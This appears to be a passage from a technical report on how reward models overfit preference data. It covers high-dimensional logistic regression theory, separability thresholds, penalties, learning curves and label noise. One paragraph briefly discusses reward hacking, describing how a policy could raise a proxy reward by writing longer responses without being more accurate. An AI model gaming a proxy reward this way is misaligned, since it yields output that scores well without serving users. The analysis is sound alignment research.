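To test the assumption of Gaussian features, Sur and Candès simulated features that take only the values 0, 1 and 2, as genetic markers do, and rescaled them to unit variance. At κ = 0.2, the fitted coefficients again scattered around a line of slope 1.499. Sur and Candès expect the results to hold for other distributions with sufficiently light tails. Because the simulated features were independent of one another, the test is weaker evidence about the hidden states of a language model.

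To test correlated features, Coolen and colleagues generated a million data sets, each with 1,000 observations and 500 parameters, in which features came in pairs with a correlation of 0.75. They fitted a penalised logistic regression to each data set. After they subtracted each coefficient's predicted mean and divided by its predicted standard deviation, the histograms of all 500 coefficients closely matched a standard Gaussian.

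The extra noise also affects tests of whether a reward head uses a particular feature, such as response length. At κ = 0.2, Sur and Candès found that the standard likelihood-ratio test gave a p-value below 5% for 10.8% of features whose true coefficient was zero. It gave a p-value below 0.01% about 14 times as often as it should. Multiplying the test's reference distribution by κσ⋆²/χ, which is about 1.17 at κ = 0.1, corrects the p-values. In their simulations at that κ, the corrected test gave p-values below 5% in 5.0% of cases.

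### From coefficients to reward differences

Neither paper applies its results to reward models, but the conversion is short. For a new comparison, with A and B in random order, the gold difference has variance γ². The proxy difference is α⋆ times the gold difference plus independent noise, so it has variance α⋆²γ² + κσ⋆². The noise term is the sum of p coefficient errors, each with variance σ⋆², multiplied by features of variance 1/n. The covariance of the gold and proxy differences is α⋆γ². Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the reward correlation,

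ρ = α⋆γ/√(α⋆²γ² + κσ⋆²),

and dividing it by the variance of the proxy difference gives the shrinkage slope,

b = α⋆γ²/(α⋆²γ² + κσ⋆²).

If the two differences are jointly Gaussian, the expected gold difference is exactly b times the proxy difference, and the proxy orders a fraction 1 − arccos(ρ)/π of pairs the same way as the gold reward. The table gives the results for γ² = 5. Its first two rows are published values, and the others are calculated from them.

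| | Gold reward | Proxy, κ = 0.1 | Proxy, κ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation factor α⋆ | 1 | 1.168 | 1.499 |
| Residual noise σ⋆ | 0 | 3.347 | 4.744 |
| Reward correlation ρ | 1 | 0.927 | 0.845 |
| Pairs ordered as by the gold reward | 100% | 88% | 82% |
| Accuracy on new labels | 79% | 76% | 73% |
| Shrinkage slope b | 1 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Mean squared error of reward differences | 0 | 1.26 | 5.75 |

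Accuracy barely reflects the problem. At κ = 0.2, the proxy agrees with 73% of new labels, and even the gold reward would agree with only 79%. But taking the proxy's reward differences at face value would overstate the gold differences by about a factor of two. When the proxy difference is 2, the fitted model implies that 88% of annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response, but the expected gold difference is 0.95 and only about 68% actually would. At κ = 0.1, the same proxy difference corresponds to an expected gold difference of 1.47, and about 78% would prefer the higher-scoring response.

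The two formulas also imply that b = ρ²/α⋆, which separates the two reasons to shrink the rewards. Dividing by α⋆ removes the inflation. The factor ρ² is needed because the noise tends to be positive among pairs with a high proxy difference, so a high difference is partly luck. At κ = 0.2, 1/α⋆ is 0.67 and ρ² is 0.71, so the two corrections are about equally large, and correcting only for the inflation would leave the rewards too large by a factor of about 1.4.

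At κ = 0.2, the uncorrected proxy has a mean squared error of 5.75. This is worse than assuming that all responses are equally good, which would give an error of 5, the variance of the gold differences. Dividing the proxy by α⋆ lowers the error to 2.00, and multiplying it by b instead lowers the error to 1.43. Coolen and colleagues derive both corrections in matrix form for general features. The first removes the bias in the coefficients, and the second minimises their squared error. With independent features of equal variance and no penalty, the second correction is multiplication by b. In their logistic simulations, the second correction always gave a smaller squared error than either the original or the unbiased estimate. They warn against choosing a correction by minimising the generalisation error of the outcome model, because this can lead to excessive bias and overconfident predictions.

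Scale affects squared error but not ordering, so a bound on one can be a poor predictor of the other. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) bounds the error in pairwise preferences by the mean squared error of the rewards. Here the proxy has a larger squared error than a constant reward but still orders 82% of pairs correctly.

Like α⋆ and σ⋆, ρ and b do not cover error on unfamiliar responses. The logistic theory describes error within the directions that the training data covers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies best-of-N, also with a linear reward and Gaussian features, but assumes that the learned reward is correct in the directions that matter for the true reward and wrong only in out-of-distribution directions. A real reward model presumably has both kinds of error.

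The Gaussian assumption also matters more for b than for α⋆. A sum of many small contributions is close to Gaussian whatever the features look like. But if one feature dominates the reward, the expected gold difference may not be linear in the proxy difference, and a single slope would be too small for some pairs and too large for others.

### Where the fit diverges

All of this requires the fit to have a finite solution, which does not exist if some set of coefficients ranks every training comparison correctly. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, derived when this happens. In the proportional limit, a finite solution exists with probability approaching 1 if κ is below

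κ_max(γ) = min over c of E[(Z − cV)₊²],

and with probability approaching 0 if κ is above it. Here (x)₊ is x when x is positive and zero otherwise, Z is a standard Gaussian variable, and V is the gold difference from rejected to preferred response divided by γ. The density of V is 2s(γv) times the standard Gaussian density.

The formula comes from geometry. We can rotate the features so that one of them carries all the signal. The values of the other p − 1 features across the n comparisons span a random subspace of n-dimensional space. The vectors that can be made non-negative on every comparison by adding a multiple of the signal feature form a cone, and the labels are separable if the subspace meets this cone. A larger subspace is more likely to meet it, and the switch to separable labels comes when the subspace's dimension exceeds the average squared distance from a random Gaussian vector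 to the cone. The formula gives that average divided by n.

The threshold is 1/2 for coin-flip labels (γ = 0) and falls towards zero as γ grows, because consistent labels are easier to separate. At γ² = 5, the formula gives about 0.33, or just over three comparisons per parameter. A linear head on the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B would need roughly 12,500 comparisons at this γ before its unpenalised fit had a finite scale. Just above that number, the scale would be finite but very large, since α⋆ goes to infinity as κ approaches the threshold.

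Candès and Sur checked the formula on 50 simulated data sets of 4,000 observations for each combination of κ and γ, using linear programming to detect separation. The predicted curve closely matched the simulated boundary. They also proved that the transition occurs within a window whose width shrinks like 1/√n, and that neither the covariance of the features nor the absence of an intercept changes the transition's location. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other models of binary choice and to elliptical feature distributions, which include the Gaussian and some distributions with heavier tails.

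Beyond the threshold, the three equations have no unique solution and, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out, the corrections based on them do not apply. A developer can test for this by running the same linear programme on the preference data. If the labels are separable, any finite reward scale depends on when training stopped or what penalty it used, and the unpenalised theory cannot correct it.

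### What an L2 penalty changes

A penalty on large coefficients keeps the fit finite on either side of the threshold. Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, prove an exact theory for penalised logistic regression using the Gaussian comparison method. In general it has six equations, because the penalty has a proximal operator of its own. For an L2 penalty that operator only rescales its input, and the system reduces to three equations again. If one adds ½λ|w|² to the total loss, with features of variance 1/n as before, the equation for the noise stays the same and the other two become

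⟨G(t − P)⟩ = λχαγ² and 1 − κ + λχ = ⟨1/(1 + χs(t)s(−t))⟩.

The gradient of the loss no longer has to be zero at the fitted coefficients, because the gradient of the penalty offsets it. As λ increases, the noise and the inflation both shrink, and once α⋆ falls below 1 the fit understates the coefficients. Because b = ρ²/α⋆ still holds for independent features, reward differences are right on average when α⋆ equals ρ², which is below 1. A penalty tuned to make the coefficients unbiased therefore leaves the reward differences too large.

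An L2 penalty changes the scale far more than the ranking when features are independent and have equal variance. With a very strong penalty, the fitted vector becomes proportional to the sum of all the feature differences (preferred minus rejected). At γ² = 5 this gives ρ = 0.89 for κ = 0.1 and 0.82 for κ = 0.2, compared with 0.93 and 0.845 without a penalty. An intermediate penalty does slightly better than either extreme. A Bayesian version of the calculation, with Gaussian gold coefficients, puts the highest ρ any method could reach at about 0.93 for κ = 0.1 and 0.86 for κ = 0.2, so most of the lost correlation at these values of κ comes from limited data rather than the choice of penalty. The penalty matters more near and beyond the threshold. At κ = 0.33, where the unpenalised scale diverges, the very strong penalty still gives ρ = 0.74.

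Coolen and colleagues find that, without a penalty, the average fitted vector points in the gold direction whatever the features' covariance matrix. A penalty generally turns the vector towards high-variance directions because, as in ridge regression, it shrinks coefficients in low-variance directions most. In a direction with variance a, the average fitted coefficient is proportional to a/(a + x) times the gold coefficient, where x measures the strength of the penalty relative to the data.

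Suppose that two features, accuracy and length, each have unit variance and a correlation of 0.75, and that the gold reward depends only on accuracy. Their sum and difference then define directions with variances 1.75 and 0.25. If x = 0.5, the penalty shrinks the gold coefficient to 78% of its value along the sum and 33% along the difference. In terms of the original features, the fitted reward has average weights of 0.56 on accuracy and 0.22 on length. The average weight on length is therefore 40% of that on accuracy, even though the gold reward does not depend on length.

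This error is almost impossible to see on the training distribution. Leaving the noise aside, the correlation between gold and proxy differences is 0.98, because longer responses are usually more accurate there. But a policy that learns to write longer responses without making them more accurate breaks that link and raises its proxy reward anyway. Liu and colleagues list overly verbose outputs among the usual signs of reward hacking, and this calculation shows one way an ordinary penalty could contribute to them. Rescaling the rewards would not help. Coolen and colleagues' matrix correction reverses the turn on average, but it requires the true covariance matrix of the features, which is hard to estimate when p is comparable to n.

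### Compared with recent bounds for reward learning

Most theory of reward learning consists of bounds, which in the linear case concern the same regression as the exact theory. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) identifies the estimation error of that regression as the key to bounding the policy's shortfall in reward. The exact theory gives the typical size of this error, but the bounds extend to situations it does not cover.

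In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyse the optimised policy directly, including its KL penalty and the gradient steps used to train it. They use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result changes when one training example is replaced. For n prompts, they bound the policy's shortfall by a term of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Stopping gradient ascent after T steps adds a term of order T^(−1/4), or T^(−1/8) for the stochastic version. The bound does not grow with the number of features, provided the training prompts nearly cover the space of features.

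However, Li and colleagues assume that the true reward of every response is available. Their n is the number of prompts, and their setting has no preference labels to overfit. Their result therefore applies to a later stage of training than α⋆ and σ⋆, and cannot replace them.

The constants are also large. One of their theorems gives conditions under which the fitted policy recovers the true coefficients exactly. For 24 features, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and rewards of size up to 1, substituting into their formula gives a requirement of more than 20 million prompts, even if the features vary equally in all directions. Worst-case guarantees can be this conservative, so the figure is not an estimate of how many prompts training needs.

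Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) study preference labels in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. They let a deep network learn any sufficiently smooth reward function, rather than assuming the reward is linear in fixed features. Their theory also covers alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model, including some that allow ties. They bound the regret, meaning the gold reward lost by choosing the response with the highest proxy reward. The bound includes the error from a network too small to represent the gold reward, an error the logistic theory excludes by assumption.

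The bound from Luo and colleagues shrinks slowly as the number of comparisons N grows. For a reward with d inputs and smoothness k (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the bound's main term scales as N^(−k/(d + 2k)), raised to a further power between 1/3 and 1. With ten inputs and k = 2, halving this term takes 128 times as many comparisons if the further power is 1, and about two million times as many if it is 1/3. By contrast, in a linear model with small κ, doubling the comparisons roughly halves the squared error of the reward differences. Luo and colleagues also leave the bound's constant unspecified, so a developer cannot calculate its value for a particular reward model.

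The further power depends on how clear the preferences are. Luo and colleagues get the fastest rate when the best response to nearly every prompt wins its comparisons by a wide margin. But in the logistic theory, a larger γ increases α⋆ and brings the point of divergence closer. The two results are compatible because regret depends only on which response ranks first. Clearer preferences can therefore make a reward model better at choosing responses even as its reward scale becomes less reliable.

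## How many dimensions a real reward model has

The right parameter count for a fine-tuned reward model depends on how far training moves the model's features. Counting every weight would put the dimension ratio κ in the thousands, where the unpenalised theory has no finite solution, but fine-tuned reward models do predict preferences on new pairs.

### Frozen features, small changes and new features

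The theory applies directly when the reward model is a linear head on frozen features, and the number of parameters is then the length of the hidden state. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) train such heads on a frozen vision-language model, and the smallest has 2,048 weights.

Fine-tuning can also adjust every weight by a very small amount. The reward then stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀,

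r̂(x, A) ≈ r₀(x, A) + ∇r₀(x, A)·(w − w₀).

This is again a linear model, whose feature vector is the gradient ∇r₀, with one entry per weight. The fit depends on these vectors only through their inner products, known as the neural tangent kernel, so it is a kernel method. The theory covers it, even with billions of features, if the features are well behaved and there is a penalty. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning often behaves this way when a prompt turns the task into predicting a missing word. A reward model replaces the word-prediction layer with a new scalar head, so this evidence may not carry over.

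When training changes the features substantially, the linear approximation fails, so the fixed-feature theory no longer applies. This probably happens in many reward models trained end to end.

### Effective dimension

Even with fixed features, the length of the feature vector can be misleading, because a few directions may hold most of the variance. With sⱼ again the eigenvalues of the feature differences' covariance matrix and λₑ the effective ridge, the effective dimension is

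D = ∑ⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λₑ).

A direction adds almost 1 to D if its variance is far above λₑ, and almost nothing if its variance is far below. D is the effective number of parameters pd₁ in the ridge formulas of Atanasov and colleagues. Their noise term is v·D₂/(n − D₂), where D₂ = pd₂ is the same sum as D but with each fraction squared.

Suppose there are 4,096 directions with variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and 10,000 comparisons. If λₑ = 0.0001, then D is about 154 and D₂ about 78, so the noise error is 0.008v. Without a penalty, the noise error is 0.69v, almost 90 times as large. But the penalty adds bias, because the fit misses most of any signal beyond roughly the hundredth direction.

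Without a penalty, and with more comparisons than parameters, D equals p whatever the eigenvalues are. Rescaling every direction to unit variance and dividing its coefficient by the same factor leaves all predictions and losses unchanged, so an unpenalised fit treats a direction with a tiny variance like any other. With a penalty, the variance matters, because a low-variance direction needs a large coefficient to affect the predictions, and the penalty discourages large coefficients.

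Early stopping has a similar effect. For squared error, gradient descent from zero recovers a fraction 1 − exp(−sⱼt) of the least-squares coefficient in direction j, where sⱼ is now the variance in the training sample and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Coefficients in directions with variance far below 1/t barely move, so stopping at t resembles a ridge penalty of about 1/t. The logistic loss has no such simple formula, but coefficients in low-variance directions again move slowly.

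### Which directions a model learns first

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) used the replica method to calculate learning curves for kernel regression in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*. As in ridge regression, the fit on average recovers a fraction sⱼ/(sⱼ + λₑ) of the true coefficient in direction j. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* uses the same fraction for its Bayesian regression. As the number of comparisons grows, λₑ falls and the fit recovers directions in order of decreasing eigenvalue.

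This ordering, called spectral bias, helps only if the target lies mostly in the high-variance directions. Canatar and colleagues measure this alignment by the share of the target's variance in the top k directions. If the top ten directions of an embedding encoded topic and length while the gold reward depended mostly on the thousandth direction, the fit would need a lot of data. Two embeddings with the same eigenvalues can therefore have very different learning curves.

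*Learning curves of generic feature maps for realistic datasets with a teacher-student model* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) proves formulas for other convex losses, including the logistic loss, and lets the target depend on features that the fitted model lacks. Frozen embeddings may lack some of what annotators care about, and the missing part of the gold reward acts like extra label noise. For example, if γ² = 5 but the embedding captures only half of that variance, a standard approximation for averaging the logistic function gives the captured part a signal strength of about 1.1 instead of 2.24.

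The learning curve is a power law if the share of the gold reward's variance in direction j falls like j^(−b), with b above 1. With n comparisons, a fit that learns the top J directions misses a share of the variance of about J^(−(b−1)) and adds noise in proportion to J/n. The J that minimizes the error grows like n^(1/b), and the error then falls like n^(−(b−1)/b). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons when b = 2 and 64 times as many when b = 1.2. When all directions have equal variance and κ is small, it takes only twice as many.

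The loss can follow a power law only while many directions remain unlearned. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) shows that the loss of a random feature model follows a power law in the size of the training set while the model is much larger than the data. With a fixed number of features, the loss eventually plateaus. A frozen head with 4,096 features should follow the same pattern.

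### Does it matter that embeddings are not Gaussian?

Hidden states are unlikely to be Gaussian, but the limiting error often depends only on the features' means and covariances. This is called Gaussian universality, and it relies on reward differences being sums of many small contributions.

Some of the evidence comes from simulations, such as Sur and Candès's test with features that take only three values. Loureiro and colleagues estimated covariances from image data sets and compared the predicted learning curves with actual fits, including fits on features taken from trained neural networks. The curves agreed in many cases. Agreement is most reliable for ridge regression, because its limiting error depends on little beyond the covariances. With logistic loss, the error depends on more of the distribution, so the assumption is riskier for reward models.

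Universality fails if comparisons differ greatly in size. Suppose that half of the pairs are near-duplicates whose feature differences have variance 0.1, while the other half have variance 1.9. The covariance matrix is still the identity. For unpenalised regression with squared error, the excess error is u times the noise variance, where u solves

average of a·u/(1 + a·u) over comparisons = κ,

and a is the variance of the comparison's feature differences. At κ = 0.4 this gives 1.19v, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.67v. The near-duplicates count as comparisons but carry little information, so κ = 0.4 understates the difficulty. Preference data sets often mix near-identical pairs with very different ones, and a developer could check for this by plotting the lengths of the feature differences.

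A dominant feature can also break universality, for example if one response refuses a request and the other complies.

### A linear head on 10,000 comparisons

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained linear heads on frozen embeddings from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 10,000 pairs from each of four preference data sets. The model's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so κ is 0.41.

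At γ² = 5, this κ is above the separability threshold of about 0.33, so an unpenalised fit would diverge. This depends on γ, which here means the strength of the part of the reward that the embedding captures. The threshold rises to 0.41 when γ falls to about 1.3, where labels agree with that part of the reward 71% of the time. If the embedding captures half of a reward with γ² = 5, γ is about 1.1 and the threshold is about 0.43, so the fit would be finite but badly inflated.

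A low effective dimension does not prevent this divergence. The coefficients that separate the data can be any size, so a direction with a millionth of the average variance counts as much towards separability as any other. A penalty or early stopping keeps the scale of the rewards finite and makes such a direction contribute almost nothing.

The table gives the results. Pukdee and colleagues tested every head on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a separate reward model had relabelled.

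| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The margin is the learned reward difference between two responses. If margins are in log-odds, as the Bradley-Terry loss implies, a typical margin gives the higher-scored response a probability above 99.98% of being preferred, but the heads order only 74% to 82% of test pairs correctly. Stopping a diverging fit partway would produce this kind of overconfidence. The change of data set and labeller could also explain some of the errors, so this is suggestive evidence at most.

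### Margins and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues argue that accuracy depends on two properties of the data. One is the size of the gold margins, since an estimate gets the order right whenever its error is smaller than the margin. To test this, they simulated rewards for 16 items, then spaced the rewards evenly while keeping the same ranking, which raised the smallest margins. Accuracy improved most when there were few comparisons, especially on pairs that had been nearly tied.

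Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the test pairs. It is the smallest possible ratio, between any two reward heads, of their mean squared disagreement on the training pairs to their mean squared disagreement on the test pairs. When it is low, two heads can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree strongly on the test pairs. In the simulations, low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

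The real data fit this account reasonably well, but with four data sets and two explanatory variables, almost any pattern would be easy to explain. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety, have large margins but low connectivity to the broader UltraFeedback test, and give the lowest accuracy. SHP has the highest connectivity, while UltraFeedback has larger margins and the highest accuracy. Learned margins are also weak evidence, because a fit past the separability threshold has large margins whether or not the gold reward does. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that the target reward is hidden and that it is unclear how to evaluate its margins in practice.

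Connectivity is a worst-case measure, and the typical error can be very different. For unpenalised regression with squared error and Gaussian features, the average excess error on shifted test pairs is

v·tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)/(n − p − 1),

where tr adds up the ratios of test variance to training variance over all directions. Suppose that one direction out of 4,096 varies 1,000 times as much in the test pairs as in training, and the rest match. Connectivity is 0.001 and the error is 1.24 times what it would be without the shift. If 41 directions are like this, connectivity is still 0.001, but the error is 11 times as large.

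The connectivity measured on UltraFeedback is a further reason for caution. It should be 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but it is 0.0009. With Gaussian features and κ = 0.41, the limited number of training pairs would lower it only to about 0.13. Either the training and test pairs differ in some directions, or the embeddings are far from Gaussian. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies the same framework to pairs built by best-of-N sampling and works out how margins and connectivity change with N.

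### Measured learning curves

With equal variances, the theory predicts that accuracy saturates quickly as comparisons are added. In the example with γ² = 5, going from five to ten comparisons per parameter halves the gap to the gold reward's accuracy, and each further doubling should roughly halve it again.

Real reward models improve more slowly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a rough fit for models trained on helpfulness comparisons,

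accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(n/80,000),

where P is the number of model parameters. If these are natural logarithms, each doubling of the data adds about one percentage point. On a second data set, about summaries, the curves changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted.

A constant gain per doubling rules out the equal-variance curve but is compatible with a slow power law. For example, suppose a power-law curve has a ceiling of 81% and an error exponent of 1/6, and reaches 72% at 80,000 comparisons. It gains 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 points over the three doublings leading up to 80,000, which would be hard to distinguish from a constant gain in noisy data. But a curve with an adjustable ceiling and exponent can match many shapes, so this match only weakly supports the theory.

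The largest recent experiment had more mixed results. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained three models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on up to 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. With more data, the loss on tests of spotting deliberately flawed answers fell as a power law for every model size. On questions with checkable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily, the smallest did not improve on any test, and the middle one got worse on some. No model improved on subjective preferences. These failures do not refute fixed-feature theory, because it predicts power laws for test pairs that resemble the training pairs, and these tests came from other sources.

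Their results on length look a lot like spectral bias. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of validation pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the longer-preferred pairs then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the shorter-preferred pairs rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. Length is easy to detect and usually predicts the label, so one would expect a model to learn it first and correct for it slowly.

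At about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model departed from a smooth power law, dropping suddenly as the gradients spiked. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model learning a better representation of preferences, which a model with fixed features could not do. The drop happened in a single run, so it is hard to rule out an accident of the optimiser.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while adding curated pairs kept raising scores. The theory would predict at least some gain if the new pairs came from the same distribution and the penalty were well chosen. The uncurated pairs probably did not help because their labels or prompts were of poorer quality, which κ does not measure.

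None of these studies predicts its curve in advance from the eigenvalues of the features and their alignment with the reward. Doing so would be a much stronger test, and with frozen embeddings it would take little compute. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on stored embeddings in under a minute on an ordinary processor, using 500 to 10,000 pairs.

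### When training changes the features

Feature learning can move the reward into directions that are easier to learn. Suppose λₑ is 0.1 and the gold reward lies along a direction with variance 0.01. The fit recovers only 9% of the coefficient on that direction. If training raises the variance to 1 and λₑ stays the same, the fit recovers 91% from the same number of comparisons.

Li, Fan and colleagues measured how much features matter in two ways. Moving the head of one model from the last layer to an earlier one raised accuracy by 5.8 points without changing κ, because every layer has the same width. When they trained on 15,000 curated preference pairs, unfreezing the rest of the model raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. But on pairs made by altering a detail in a caption, training only the head did as well as full fine-tuning.

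Sun and colleagues also found that the benefit of fine-tuning depends on the task. On comparisons about harmlessness, models trained on frozen embeddings matched fine-tuned ones. On helpfulness, a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model did better and gained more from additional or cleaner labels. With few or very noisy labels, frozen embeddings were as good or better. Aouad and colleagues found that peak gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but they fine-tuned all the weights of their reward models, so this result also reflects feature learning.

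Theory has only begun to explain when feature learning helps. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025) solve a simplified model trained with squared error. If the starting kernel can already represent the target well, feature learning leaves the power-law exponents unchanged. For much harder targets, it can nearly double the exponent with which error falls over training time. Montanari and Zhou's 2026 results cover some non-convex fits, but only for a specific algorithm on simplified models that differ greatly from a fine-tuned transformer.

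The main difficulty in correcting rewards is that fine-tuning makes the features depend on the labels. The hidden states can then contain label noise, and a calculation that treats them as fixed would underestimate the overfitting. A developer could avoid this by fine-tuning on half the data, freezing the model, and refitting only the head on the other half. The second half is fresh data given the frozen features, so the linear theory applies again. With 300,000 comparisons in total and 4,096 features, κ for the refit would be 0.027. However, each stage uses only half of the comparisons, and related comparisons, such as those that share a prompt, have to stay in the same half for the second half to be fresh.

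## Noise in the preference labels

Preference labels are noisy for several reasons. Two responses may be so close in quality that a careful annotator could pick either. An annotator may misread the question or click the wrong button. Annotators may want different things from a response, and people's choices may form cycles, which no reward can reproduce. The formulas for α⋆ and σ⋆ assume that close calls are the only source of noise.

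### Close calls are the signal strength

In one reading of the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator perceives the gold reward difference plus a random error, and picks A if the total is positive. The error follows a logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.3. At γ² = 5, the gold differences therefore account for 60% of the variance in what annotators perceive. If the errors were twice as large, dividing both the gold differences and the errors by two would give the same model with γ halved. More close calls therefore mean a smaller γ, so they need no separate noise parameter and the replica formulas hold unchanged.

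This makes γ measurable from agreement between annotators. On a pair with gold difference t, two independent annotators agree with probability s(t)² + s(−t)². Averaging over Gaussian differences gives

agreement = 1 − 2 × average of s(t)s(−t),

which is 72% at γ² = 5. The gold reward matches a single label with probability s(|t|), which averages to the 79% accuracy given earlier. It does better than a second annotator because it makes no random errors of its own. If 70% of people prefer A, for example, two annotators agree 58% of the time, but a model that always picks A is right 70% of the time.

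A reward model's accuracy on human labels can therefore exceed the rate at which people agree with each other. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark in which professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupation, reports that experts agree with each other 71% of the time and that an automated grader agrees with them 66% of the time. If the experts' disagreement comes from close calls, a perfect grader would agree with them 79% of the time. The automated grader would then be 13 points below the best possible score, although it is only 5 points below the rate at which experts agree with each other.

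Figures from three newer data sets can be converted in the same way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between the same chatbot responses twice, three days apart. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected preferences about how AI agents handle private information, and *WorldJen* (2026) had seven annotators compare AI-generated videos. The last two columns of the table were calculated for this report, assuming that reward differences are Gaussian and that close calls are the only source of label noise.

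| Data set | Agreement | Implied γ | Accuracy of the gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (same person twice) | 68.0% | 1.8 | 76% |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 78.1% | 3.2 | 84% |
| *WorldJen* | 66.9% | 1.7 | 75% |
| *GDPval* | 71% | 2.1 | 79% |

So γ² = 5 (γ = 2.24) is a reasonable example, but the range is wide and the individual figures are rough. The repeat study covers only 75 comparisons, so its standard error is about five percentage points. For *PrivacyAlign*, the reported chance-corrected agreement, a Cohen's kappa of 0.606, implies that annotators would agree by chance 44% of the time. With only two answers, chance agreement would be at least 50%, so there was probably a third answer, such as a tie, which makes the conversion less reliable.

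Other common statistics cannot be converted. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* reports the average share of annotators who chose the majority answer. With four annotators per comparison, that share would average 69% even if they chose at random.

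γ also depends on which pairs the developer collects. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, generated several reports for each query and kept only the two best, because easy comparisons teach a model less about fine distinctions. This lowers γ even if the annotators are as careful as before.

The repeat study is the most direct evidence that close calls matter, because differences in values between people can't explain why someone changes their own choice after three days. People picked the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had rated it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had rated it slightly better. Close calls would produce this gap, unlike careless clicks at a constant rate, but there were so few comparisons that it could be due to chance.

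### Flipped labels

Suppose that the annotator makes a Bradley-Terry choice, and that a fraction ε of the labels are then reversed at random. The probability that the label favours A becomes

q(t) = ε + (1 − 2ε)s(t).

With ε = 0.05, this probability never goes below 5% or above 95%. Flips raise the rate at which a response that is better by 6 loses from about one comparison in 400 to one in 19. The logistic loss penalizes these upsets heavily, and the fit can reduce the penalty only by shrinking all the rewards. The fit is now misspecified, because no choice of coefficients makes s match q.

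With unlimited data and Gaussian features, the fit still finds the right direction but shrinks the gold coefficients. Setting the average gradient of the loss to zero shows that, at γ² = 5, they are multiplied by 0.77 if the flip rate ε is 5% and by 0.61 if ε is 10%. The fit is sure to find the right direction only if the flip rate is constant across pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models flips whose probability depends on the content of the pair. If annotators mostly mislabel pairs that differ in technical accuracy, for example, the fit would shrink the weight on accuracy more than the other weights.

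Coolen and colleagues assume that the fitted model is the one that generated the data, so their equations need a small change to cover flipped labels. The teacher now flips some labels, and the student does not account for this. The student's loss is unchanged, so the proximal operator stays the same. The labels enter the three equations only through the weight 2s(G) on each gold difference G, which becomes 2q(G). Replica symmetry still holds because the loss is still convex.

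Solving the modified equations shows that overfitting and flipped labels can hide each other's effect on the average size of the coefficients. At γ² = 5 with 5% of labels flipped, the inflation factor starts at 0.77 when κ is close to zero, rises with κ, and passes 1 at a κ of about 0.17. At that κ the coefficients are right on average, so a developer who checked only their average size would detect neither problem. But the coefficients still have random errors. The reward correlation is about 0.83, and the shrinkage slope is about 0.69, so the proxy overstates reward differences by a factor of about 1.4.

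Flips also mean that agreement alone does not determine γ. Agreement would be 72% with γ = 2.24 and no flips, or with γ of about 3.0 and 5% flips. The predicted overfitting differs between the two cases.

#### Can a developer find the flips?

Looking at individual comparisons doesn't help much in identifying flipped labels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) consider someone who knows the gold difference d exactly and has to say whether a label was flipped. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, even the best rule is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp|d|), or 12% when d is 2.

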